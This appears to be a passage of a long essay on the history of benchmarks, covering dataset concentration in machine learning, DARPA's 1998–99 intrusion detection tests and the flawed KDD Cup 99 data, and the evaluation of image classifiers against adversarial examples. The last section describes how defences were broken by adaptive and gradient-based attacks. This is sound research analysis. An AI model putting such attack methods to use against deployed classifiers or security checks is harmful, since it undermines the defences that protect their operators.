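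Suppose an area has 100 papers and four datasets, with 70 papers using the first dataset and ten using each of the others. The differences add up to 360 and the denominator is 800, which gives a score of 0.45, or 0.60 after correction. The median research area also had a corrected score of 0.60 in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each area, Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration had risen by about 0.11 since 2015. In the example, the same rise would take the leading dataset from roughly 60 papers to 70.

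In most areas, most papers used datasets created for a different task, even though the area had produced plenty of its own. ImageNet's creators meant it for recognising and locating objects, but researchers now also use it to test image generators. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), an interview about the study, Koch says that about 12 of some 400 institutions created the datasets behind at least half of all use, mostly through one or two datasets each. He thinks authors choose well-known datasets partly for legitimacy, even when a less familiar one would suit the task better.

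In the same interview, Koch stresses that the study did not test whether this concentration does any harm. The study also can't explain the change of 2013, because its data begin in 2015. Concentration on a few datasets does not seem to be the reason researchers converge on one method. Language researchers adopted deep learning as thoroughly as vision researchers did, even though they created more of their own datasets, borrowed fewer, and saw concentration rise more slowly, if at all.

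The finding about institutions is more worrying than the one about datasets. Whoever builds a popular dataset decides which version of a problem thousands of other people will work on. Good datasets can cost millions of dollars, so this influence goes mainly to rich universities and companies, most of them in North America. Koch proposes grants for creating datasets elsewhere.

### Did benchmarks cause the monoculture?

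The University of Chicago's *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, a summary of Koch's research, describes the field's move from peer review to benchmarking as pivotal in its narrowing to deep learning. The proposed mechanism is that if researchers can publish in the best venues only by reporting the highest accuracy yet, their safest plan is to improve the current best system slightly. An original method will probably score worse at first, a problem Bourlard had complained about in speech recognition.

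But for about 25 years this incentive did not produce a monoculture. Koch and Peterson describe how methods went in and out of fashion. Decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s, support vector machines took over in the mid-1990s, and a more flexible family of Bayesian models became a serious rival in the 2000s. Neural networks competed throughout. Benchmarks then seem to have helped new methods displace old ones.

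At that time reviewers and theorists still rewarded qualities besides accuracy. Papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data could look good even if its final accuracy was only second best. Under Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning, a good method needed little data and computing time. Vladimir Vapnik's theory gave reasons to prefer simple models.

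A shortage of data and computing power had kept any one method from getting far ahead, but it then eased. In 2007 Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics chips could greatly speed up the training of neural networks, and ImageNet supplied enough labelled pictures to train a large one. According to Koch and Peterson, other methods could not make nearly as much use of the added data or computing power. Google, Facebook and other companies then hired leading researchers and built laboratories. By 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion a year on AI research, compared with somewhat more than $6 billion from the US government. An Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the easiest option because it guaranteed at least some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable.

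Theory and peer review lost influence over the same period. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper on training support vector machines efficiently. In their speech they recalled the conference's "rigor police" of ten years earlier and compared deep learning to alchemy, because nobody understood why it worked. LeCun replied that sticking to methods because they have a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light. Koch and Peterson think that once only accuracy counted, slow institutions such as peer review became optional.

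It is unclear how much of this was cause and how much was effect. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later preprint covering the same history, describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and deep learning. Benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large networks excel. Large networks are also so opaque that reviewers can't easily judge them in any other way, which makes benchmarks more important. This account is more plausible than one in which benchmarks simply came first and monoculture followed. It explains why benchmarks had such different effects before and after 2012, since the two could not reinforce each other until large networks became practical.

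Neither version has a comparison case, such as an AI field with the same chips, data and money but no leaderboards. The closest evidence comes from other sciences. *From inference to prediction* (2026) tracks the use of machine learning across four broad domains of science. Since 2015, work using deep learning and AI has grown faster than total research output in all four, while work using logistic and linear regression, two older statistical methods, has stagnated or fallen behind. Few of these sciences are organised around leaderboards, so deep learning can evidently spread without them. But logistic regression remains well established in medicine, where researchers validate their results differently, so standards of evaluation may still affect how far deep learning spreads. Koch and Peterson would add that fields that adopt deep learning tend to adopt benchmarks with it.

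The most defensible conclusion is that benchmarks made the field converge faster on whichever method scored best, and that chips, data and money determined that this method would be deep learning and that nothing else would catch up. Without benchmarks, the field might have adopted deep learning more slowly. Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, thinks this might have taken many more years, or might still not have happened. He considers the speed a benefit. Critics and defenders of benchmarks therefore largely agree that ImageNet mattered, but disagree about whether its influence was good.

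### Did deep learning win because it was better?

The obvious defence of the benchmark is that it identified the better method. Neural networks were out of fashion in 2012, and one would not have won by ten points if the contest had favoured established methods. If researchers then dropped the alternatives because they worked less well, the field was learning from evidence. This defence would fail if the scores reflected only the quirks of the ImageNet photographs. Researchers had tested their systems on the same pictures for years, often on a portion whose labels were public, so there was good reason to worry that they had tuned their systems to those pictures.

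Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set to check this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Recht was one of the two researchers who had given the alchemy speech. The team followed the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid Mechanical Turk workers to check them, using nearly the same instructions. They then tested dozens of existing systems on 10,000 of these new photographs, counting only each system's first answer.

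Every system did worse, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best system from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order of the systems hardly changed, and a simple formula predicted the new accuracy from the old:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A system that scored 60% on the old test would score about 46% on the new one, and a system that scored 80% would score about 69%. The better system loses less, so its lead grows from 20 points to about 22.

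There are three possible reasons for the fall. The new sample might have been unlucky, but with 10,000 photographs chance explains a difference of only about one point. Researchers might have fitted their systems to the old photographs, but then the later systems, which were built after years of work to raise scores on those photographs, should have lost the most, and they lost the least. Recht and colleagues favour the third explanation, that the new photographs were slightly harder, though they admit they can't rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every system's score by the same amount.

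They supported their explanation with a second experiment. For each candidate photograph, they knew what share of the workers had agreed that it showed the object. They made three test sets, all with correct labels, in which the average agreement was 73%, 85% and 93%. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the first set, 3.2 points lower for the second and 2.1 points higher for the third. A small change in how they chose the pictures therefore moved the scores by about 14 points, roughly the difference between the weakest and strongest networks since AlexNet. A statement such as "the system is 83% accurate" or "the system is better than a person" means little unless the reader knows how the pictures were chosen. Scores have also fallen on tests with deliberately altered images.

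The replication is strong evidence that progress among neural networks was real, but much weaker evidence that networks deserved to displace everything else. Nearly all the systems that Recht and colleagues tested on ImageNet were convolutional networks. To represent the older approach, they had to write their own version of the method behind the 2012 runners-up. Their version's top-5 accuracy was 17 points below the published figure, and it came last on both tests. The original ten-point gap is better evidence that networks were ahead, but it too applies only to systems with over a million training photographs.

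Recht and colleagues also suggest that hill climbing might have done so little damage partly because the networks were similar. A test set becomes misleading when researchers can choose among systems that fit its quirks in many different ways, and similar networks trained by similar procedures offer fewer such ways. The networks did make many of the same errors on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. If this explanation is right, ImageNet's reliability was partly a product of the monoculture, and its test set might have become misleading sooner in a more varied field. Recht and colleagues had little evidence to decide between this explanation and another, that researchers had made sufficiently limited use of the test set.

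### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt uses results like these to defend benchmarks in general. He accepts all the standard complaints he lists, including that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and give large companies an advantage. He argues that benchmarks still worked, because their rankings hold up in new settings, and he considers rankings the main thing science gets from them.

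Evidence beyond Recht and colleagues' study also suggests that model rankings carry over between datasets. Popular systems rank largely the same on CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories of tiny pictures, as they do on ImageNet. ImageNet rankings also carry over well to many other datasets. In the most demanding test, researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web pictures, making it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

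*Position* cites research that suggests the opposite, including a 2021 analysis by Dehghani and colleagues, who called the choice of test set a "benchmark lottery" because it often decides which method wins. Both findings can hold, because large differences carry over to new data and small ones often don't. In Recht and colleagues' results, AlexNet stayed near the bottom on both tests, but the system that came first on the old photographs came third on the new ones, and the system in fourth place moved up to first. The scores of those two systems on the old photographs had differed by half a point. Researchers could therefore rely on ImageNet to show that one design was much better than another, but a slightly higher score was not enough to justify a paper with no other result.

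Hardt's evidence counters the charge that the rankings were wrong, but it doesn't address Koch and Peterson's main complaint, that methods were ranked only on accuracy. ImageNot matched ImageNet's size, so it can't show which method would win with a thousand photographs instead of a million, and none of these studies ranked methods by how well people could understand their answers. Koch and Peterson note that millions of data scientists and academics still use the older methods where training a deep network is impractical or where other qualities matter. These methods lost their place in leading AI research while they were still useful for things the metric didn't measure. This suggests that they were displaced, though some may have been mature enough to need less research.

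Koch and Peterson's interviewees also worried about what would happen if scaling stopped producing gains. François Chollet, a Google researcher at the time, told them that the field had been getting diminishing returns for years and would look for new directions only when the current approach stalled. Deep learning systems have become far more capable since then, so the field has not yet had to find out whether it maintained enough alternatives.

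Hardt limits his defence of benchmarks to the ImageNet period, when everyone trained on the same data. Language model developers train on huge collections of web text, and outsiders usually can't tell what these contain. A weaker model can rank higher because its training data happened to resemble the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them.

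## Computer security: DARPA's intrusion detection tests of 1998 and 1999

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Many look for signatures, patterns known from earlier attacks. Others are anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and flag anything unusual, so in principle they can catch new attacks. In the late 1990s DARPA was funding research on both kinds and needed a way to compare them.

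DARPA sponsored MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to run the tests. The team included Richard Lippmann, who had earlier compared speech recognisers with human listeners. In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lippmann, Fried and colleagues explain that they wanted the tests to do for intrusion detection what DARPA's evaluations had done for speech recognition. Unlike someone dictating to a speech recogniser, an attacker wants the system to fail and may adapt after learning how a defence works.

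### A simulated air base

The organisers first considered recording the traffic on a working network and attacking it, but this would have exposed private messages and could have damaged the network. Removing the private information would have meant examining every email, file transfer and web visit. They therefore simulated the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet. Programs imitated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending email, browsing the web and editing documents. Special software made a few real computers look like thousands. The organisers generated the text of some emails to match the word-pair frequencies in about 10,000 real messages.

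They then attacked a few of the base's machines in four broad ways:

- Probes: scanning a network for information and weak points.
- Denial of service: overloading or crashing a machine or service.
- Remote-to-local: gaining access to a machine from outside, without an account on it.
- User-to-root: turning an ordinary account into one with full control of the machine.

Six research groups took part in 1998. They received seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, then two weeks of unlabelled test traffic. The organisers launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types in all, 120 of them in the test traffic. Some types appeared only in the test, including four that the laboratory had devised for it.

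### Detection rate and false alarms per day

Each system gave every network session a score for how likely it was to be part of an attack. The organisers ranked the sessions by score and counted how many attacks and harmless sessions a system would flag at different thresholds. Suppose that at one threshold a system flags 90 of the 120 attacks and 200 harmless sessions over the ten days of the test. Its detection rate is 75%, with 20 false alarms a day. A stricter threshold might flag 60 attacks and 30 harmless sessions, for a detection rate of 50% and three false alarms a day. A graph of the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

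Lippmann and colleagues mostly compared systems at ten false alarms a day. They thought that hundreds a day would make a system almost unusable, because security staff would stop believing the alarms and waste hours dismissing them. In this respect the metric was better designed than the word error rate, because it took the system's users into account.

### Familiar attacks and new ones

The best system in 1998 detected about 75% of all the attacks with fewer than two false alarms a day. At ten false alarms a day, the top two systems in each category detected between 63% and 93% of the attacks whose types were in the training data. For new types, their detection rate was below 25% in two of the four categories, denial of service and remote-to-local. In the other two, they detected new types about as well as old ones, but the new attacks closely resembled the old.

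The laboratory focused the 1999 round on new attacks. It also added a Windows machine, attacks from inside the base and stealthy versions of old attacks. Eight groups entered 18 systems, which faced more than 200 attacks of 58 types. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, reports that the best systems in each category, at no more than ten false alarms a day, detected an average of 72% of old attacks that were not stealthy, but only 19% of new ones. All 18 systems missed every instance of ten attack types.

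The organisers also asked participants why their systems had missed attacks. Some systems had no rule for an attack that was plainly visible in the data, and others did not monitor the network service that the attacker used. Many of these gaps were deliberate, because DARPA's researchers had been told to work on detection methods instead of writing complete rule sets. A low score could therefore mean either that a method was poor or that its rules were incomplete.

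The tests influenced research. According to the laboratory, the 1998 results shifted DARPA's research goals towards techniques for detecting new attacks. More than 90 sites had downloaded some or all of the 1998 data by the time the 1999 results appeared.

### Why a 1% false alarm rate is too high

Attacks are rare compared with harmless activity, so even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, and one event in 100,000 is an attack. Out of ten million events:

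| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless events | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |

With about a thousand false alarms for each true one, an analyst who investigates an alarm has roughly a 0.1% chance of finding an attack. Catching the last 1% of attacks would make almost no difference to that chance. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%. Neglecting how rare attacks are is called the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson applied to intrusion detection in 1999.

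DARPA had set a goal of a 0.1% false alarm rate. John McHugh, a security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, asked what the rate was a percentage of. A system might make one decision for each packet (a small unit of network data) or one for each session, which can contain many packets. The simulated base had about 66,000 normal sessions a day, so a 0.1% rate per session would mean about 66 false alarms a day. At the same rate, a system that made a million decisions a day would produce 1,000.

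Counting false alarms per day avoids this ambiguity, but it makes the result depend on how busy the network is. Ten false alarms a day on the simulated base was 0.015% of normal sessions. On a network with a hundred times as many sessions, the same detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, far more than the organisers considered usable.

### McHugh's critique

The simulated base had little network traffic. In his 2000 critique, *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh examined four days of the 1998 training data and found average traffic of 9 to 51 kilobits per second. A building at Portland State University with about 100 workstations averaged about 500 kilobits per second. He thought the evaluated systems might raise ten to a hundred times as many false alarms per day on busier networks.

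McHugh was also worried about the content of the traffic. Real networks carry a lot of strange but harmless data, much of it from badly written software, and some of it looks just like an attack. As far as he could tell, the simulation included none of this data. The laboratory described the traffic as similar to that of real Air Force bases, but it had published no evidence that detectors would raise false alarms on it at a similar rate. He concluded that the false alarm results deserved little weight.

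McHugh also considered the mix of attacks unrealistic. The 1998 data included 114 user-to-root attacks but only 64 probes, although probes were by far the most common kind in practice. The mix affects any overall detection rate. A detector that catches 90% of probes and 30% of other attacks would score 42% on the laboratory's mix, but 84% on a network where nine attacks in ten are probes. The laboratory's researchers played down the overall rate at a 1999 meeting, but according to McHugh, DARPA clearly wanted a single number for comparing systems.

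McHugh traced the practice of counting false alarms per unit of time to word spotting, a branch of speech research in which systems detect particular words. A founder of Verbex, a speech company, told him that the measure reflected how many alarms a military user could handle. The laboratory's researchers came from this field and brought the measure with them. McHugh objected that they had not checked whether it suited computer networks, where the volume of data varies far more than the rate of speech.

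The scoring could also favour some methods over others. ROC curves suit detectors that give graded scores, but many entrants' systems either matched a pattern or did not. For 1999 the organisers asked for graded scores, and someone suggested that a system could report 50% confidence if it had recognised two of the four steps in an attack. McHugh considered this clearly wrong, because matching half a pattern does not mean there is a 50% chance of an attack.

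McHugh's criticisms weaken the main finding, the poor results on new attacks, less. An anonymous reviewer of his article pointed out that these results hardly depended on the background traffic or the scoring, and McHugh agreed. He added that the laboratory could probably have shown the same thing with much less work. Some participants credited the programme with much of their progress, while others told him they had spent a third to a half of their effort on the evaluation for little or no benefit.

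### The laboratory's revisions

The laboratory had already changed several things for the 1999 evaluation before McHugh's article appeared. It simplified the scoring and wrote down the base's security policy, which helped settle what counted as an attack. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* page notes that two of the three training weeks contained no attacks, so that anomaly detectors could learn from normal traffic. The evaluation also included an analysis of missed attacks and false alarms, which McHugh and others had suggested and which he thought was probably much more useful than the scores.

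In their paper on the 1999 round, Lippmann and colleagues warned that the low false alarm rates might be due to the small volume and steady pattern of the simulated traffic, and they planned to check the rates on live traffic. They also planned to spend the year 2000 helping developers improve their systems instead of testing them again, whereas the speech programme had tested its participants about once or twice a year.

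The laboratory then developed a test bed called LARIAT, which *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* (Haines, Rossey and Lippmann) presents as a way to simplify developing and evaluating detectors. Three of the laboratory's researchers later wrote *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (Mell, Hu and colleagues) with two from NIST. The paper acknowledges that there was still no "comprehensive and scientifically rigorous methodology" for testing these systems.

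### Clues left by the simulation

McHugh had mainly criticised how the laboratory made and validated its data. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university department's server. They found signs of simulation artefacts, accidental features that could help a detector identify attacks.

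One artefact involved "time to live", a number in every packet that falls by one each time a router forwards the packet. In most of the background traffic this number was 127 or 254, while the values 126 and 253 appeared only in attacks. An anomaly detector trained on the normal traffic could flag 126 just because that value was absent from its training data. It would catch attacks with few false alarms without learning anything that would help on a real network. The difference probably arose because the organisers generated attacks and background traffic on different machines.

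This flaw favoured anomaly detection, the approach that had looked promising for detecting new attacks. A researcher who followed the laboratory's advice and tested an anomaly detector on its data could therefore get a good result for the wrong reason. Mahoney and Chan's finding makes a detection rate on this data weak evidence unless the researcher also shows which features the detector used to identify the attacks, though it does not prove that every good result was false.

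Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, describe the data as still widely used despite its known artefacts. They could easily find many of these artefacts with their own network analysis tool.

### KDD Cup 1999

An even more popular dataset came from the 1998 test. For the KDD Cup, a data-mining contest held in 1999, researchers converted the recorded traffic into a table of about five million training records. Each record described one connection with 41 features, such as the number of failed login attempts, and a label marking it as normal or as part of a particular type of attack. People could now work on intrusion detection without knowing much about networks. The contest drew 24 entrants. Engen, Vincent and Phalp report in *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data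 set* that researchers used the data widely for nearly a decade, although their published findings did not agree.

The conversion undid one of the laboratory's sensible scoring rules. In the original test, an attack counted once however many packets it involved, but in the table a single flood of traffic could produce hundreds of thousands of almost identical records. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009) found that 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. Among attack records in the training data, 93% were duplicates. Earlier researchers had noted that two types of denial-of-service attack made up over 71% of the test data. A detector that recognised those two could therefore score well even if it missed the rarer attacks that give an intruder control of a machine.

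To find out how hard the data were to classify, Tavallaee and colleagues trained seven standard machine learning methods on three random samples each, without adjusting any settings. All 21 resulting classifiers correctly labelled the same 98% of the training records and the same 87% of the test records. Many published studies had taken both their training and test examples from the official training data, so a standard method with no tuning could score 98% on their tests.

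The duplicates could also distort comparisons between methods. In another experiment, a support vector machine correctly classified only 65% of the original test records, well below the other methods, largely because it misclassified one record that appeared many times. It was the only method that did better on a new test set without duplicates. On ImageNet, by contrast, the ranking of systems hardly changed when Recht and colleagues collected new photographs.

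The base-rate problem was also hard to see in the dataset, because about 80% of its test records were attacks. A detector that caught 99% of them and flagged 1% of normal records would raise about 400 true alarms for every false one. In the example above, where attacks were one event in 100,000, the same detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every true one.

Tavallaee and colleagues released a corrected version called NSL-KDD. They removed the duplicates and kept a larger share of the records that their classifiers had often misclassified, which made it easier to tell methods apart. They acknowledged that the data still had some of the problems McHugh had identified and might not represent real networks well, but they recommended it because so few public datasets existed.

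### Why companies rarely used the published detectors

By 2009 researchers were reporting anomaly detectors that caught 98% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%, but Tavallaee and colleagues found few commercial products that used anomaly detection. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, who had long experience of monitoring working networks, tried to explain this gap in their 2010 paper "Outside the Closed World".

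They argued that machine learning is better at recognising more examples of something it has already seen than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector must find attacks after learning only from normal activity. Normal traffic also varies so much that unusual activity is often harmless.

Errors also do more harm in security than in many other uses of machine learning. A shopper can ignore a bad book recommendation, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Even a correct alarm may be of little help if it only flags traffic as unusual, because the analyst still has to work out what happened and whether it matters.

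Sommer and Paxson considered the DARPA and KDD data too old for any current study, but they did not think better data alone would solve the problem. They advised researchers to target a narrower range of attacks, test on real traffic, and examine why a detector succeeded or failed instead of just reporting its detection rate. Their account is based on experience and argument, so it can't establish how much each difficulty contributed. The base-rate calculation supports their point about errors, since a detector with a 1% false alarm rate could look excellent in a paper and be useless on a busy network.

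In intrusion detection, academic researchers favoured anomaly detection, while commercial products mostly relied on known attack patterns. The KDD data probably encouraged this split, since researchers could keep publishing high scores even if nobody used their detectors. In image recognition, by contrast, companies quickly adopted the methods that won on the benchmark.

### Successor datasets

Later datasets addressed some of these complaints. Kyoto 2006+ used about three years of real traffic, starting in November 2006. CICIDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, again used simulated users and staged attacks, but with newer software and attack types.

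Newer datasets were not necessarily more reliable. In "Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset" (2021), Gints Engelen, Vera Rimmer and Wouter Joosen found errors in how CICIDS2017's creators had generated traffic, grouped packets into connections, calculated features and labelled attacks. They reconstructed or relabelled more than 20% of the records, and machine learning methods performed noticeably better on the corrected version. "Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets" (2024), by Robert Flood, Engelen and colleagues, found recurring faults in several popular datasets, including wrong labels and attack traffic with too little variety.

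## Adversarial examples: one measure of robustness for image classifiers

In 2013, the year after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, Christian Szegedy and colleagues made a leading network mislabel photographs that it had labelled correctly before. They did this by changing the pixels so slightly that people usually saw no difference. An adversarial example is any input that someone has designed to make a machine learning system fail, including a spam email misspelled to get past a filter. In research on image classifiers, the term usually means a picture with changes this small.

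Measuring this weakness requires a worst-case test. Suppose there are 1,000 possible small changes to each picture, and a classifier gives the wrong label after only one of them. The classifier is right 99.9% of the time if testers choose the change at random, but always wrong if an attacker chooses it. Tests with blurred or noisy pictures are average-case tests, because nobody chooses the blur or noise to cause a mistake. DARPA's intrusion detection tests fell in between, since the organisers staged real attacks but did not tailor them to each detector.

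### The 8/255 rule

By 2018 nearly all research on defending image classifiers followed one rule, which researchers most often applied to CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. A computer stores each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255. The attacker may change every value in the picture, but none by more than 8, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. A classifier f passes on a picture x with the true label y if

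f(x + δ) = y for every δ with max|δᵢ| ≤ 8/255

Here δ is the list of changes to the colour values, on a scale where 255 counts as 1. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures on which the classifier passes.

According to Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, the researchers who introduced the rule meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. The rule is precise, so two laboratories that use the same limit can compare their results. It also saves money. A horse with slightly different colours is presumably still a horse, so testers can reuse the original label instead of paying people to look at each altered picture.

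The exact score, however, is almost impossible to calculate. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and each can change in up to 17 ways, so nobody can check every combination. Testers instead run programs that search for a harmful change. If a program finds one, the classifier has failed on that picture. If it finds none, either no harmful change exists or the program missed it. The measured score is therefore only an upper limit on the exact one, and a weak search makes a defence look stronger than it is. In the later DARPA speech tests, every laboratory used the same scoring program, whereas the people who built a defence for an image classifier also decided how hard to attack it.

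### Nine defences re-tested

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. Seven of the nine relied on hiding the gradient, which indicates what small changes to an image would most increase the network's error. The usual attacks use the gradient to find such changes, so they failed against these defences even though the changes still existed. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

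| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy when re-tested |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 33% | 0% |

The two defences that did not hide the gradient held up. Both used adversarial training, in which developers train the network to label altered pictures correctly. The better known of the two, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Combining adversarial training with thermometer encoding, which converts colours into coarse steps, had a published accuracy of 80%, but the combination actually did worse than adversarial training alone.

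The developers of the resizing defence had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues recommended adaptive testing to prevent such mistakes. In an adaptive test, the tester designs an attack after the defence is finished, knowing how it works and bound only by the stated limits. They compared this to a final check on held-out data. Unlike a held-out test set, which is the same for everyone, an adaptive test differs for each defence and depends on the tester's skill, so it is a poor basis for a ranking.

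Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs that a defence was only hiding the gradient, such as a weak attack succeeding more often than a strong one. Other researchers began to use the list as a test that a defence could pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out, much as Athalye and colleagues had, that the signs do not catch every case, so passing proves little.

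### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) created *RobustBench* to rank defences against adversarial examples fairly, using a strong test. More than 3,000 papers on the subject had appeared by then, and it was often unclear which defences worked. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a set of four automated attacks with no settings for developers to adjust. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to make the classifier mislabel. The organisers normally run the test themselves instead of relying on developers' figures.

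AutoAttack is public and fixed, so a developer could build a defence that resists AutoAttack and little else. The organisers therefore invite adaptive tests from outsiders and rank each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. One defence had a published accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and a simple adaptive attack to 7.4%. Because of this case, the organisers added an automatic warning to AutoAttack for results that might be unreliable.

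The organisers also excluded three kinds of defence that standard attacks can't test reliably: those with no usable gradient, those that behave randomly, and those that run their own search while classifying an image. They acknowledged that the exclusions might bias the leaderboard, but thought reliable scores mattered more than accepting every method.

The table shows how the best CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench has risen, by the year in which researchers published each model.

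| Year | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% |

An ordinary, undefended network scores 0%, although it labels 94.8% of the unaltered pictures correctly. The 2024 model was still first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). A rival model, MeanSparse, scored 75.3% on AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an adaptive test lowered its score to 73.1%.

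Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) present the leading model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained it on 300 million artificial images. They predicted that scores with this approach would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

They then showed people some of the altered pictures that had fooled their model. From this small study they estimated that people would also score about 90% on the test, because roughly one altered picture in ten no longer matched its original label. This undermines the assumption that a change within the limit never alters the right answer, which had made the measure easy to apply. A classifier could score 100% only by giving some pictures labels that people would consider wrong.

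### Do attackers need small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that they had looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes and found none. Researchers often gave the example of a subtly altered stop sign that causes a self-driving car to crash, but a vandal could knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the video to avoid automatic detection, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers create their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

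The rule is also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually changes some colour values by far more than 8.

Gilmer and colleagues added that many defences made classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, which helps an attacker who submits such pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 98 defended models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Their average accuracy on unaltered pictures was 87.5%, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. Older or weaker designs explain part of that gap, but the defended models were still 7.6 points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. According to Bunzel, papers on defences rarely report this comparison.

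Practitioners seem to have shared some of these doubts. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but described the threat as futuristic. The paper attributes this view partly to the rules researchers had been using.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique and had helped introduce the small-change rule, disagreed with parts of the critique. He argued in the paper's notes that work based on the rule could be useful basic research with later benefits for security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a similar reason. Changes that hardly affect people can reduce a classifier with better-than-human accuracy to guessing, so people and the classifier must make decisions in very different ways. The paper considers this difference worth understanding even if no attacker ever exploits it.

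Others reply that the simple problem has to come first. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that if researchers can't make progress on well-defined problems, there is little hope for vaguer ones. Logic partly supports this view, because an attacker who may make large changes may also make small ones, so a classifier that withstands every attack must withstand small changes too. Croce and colleagues therefore call small-change robustness "necessary but not sufficient".

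A system can be reasonably secure even if its classifier doesn't withstand every attack. Gilmer and colleagues mention phones that check the depth of a face as well as its picture, and websites that could ban a user after one attempt to upload forbidden images. Neither precaution would raise the classifier's robust accuracy. A low score is therefore good evidence that a classifier should not be the only safeguard, but weak evidence about the security of the whole system.

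### Did robustness carry over?

The hope that solutions to the toy problem would carry over was only partly fulfilled. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy tended to do better on blurred or noisy pictures and on pictures from new sources, though these models were often already more accurate on ordinary pictures. Models trained under the small-change rule were generally worse than ordinary ones at detecting when a picture belonged to none of the categories they were trained on. Hermansky and Morgan had complained that speech researchers neglected this ability.

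Defences did worse when attackers made other kinds of change. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this defence under the small-change rule, but its accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers altered only the background and left the digits easy to read. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 points for ten RobustBench models when attackers may choose among several limits on the size of a change instead of one. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) finds that robust ImageNet models do not necessarily sort pictures as people do.

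These findings suggest that training against small changes gives some protection against accidental damage to a picture, but much less against an attacker who ignores the test's limits on changes. This may be because the best defences were trained on the kind of change the test uses.

### The harder case of language models

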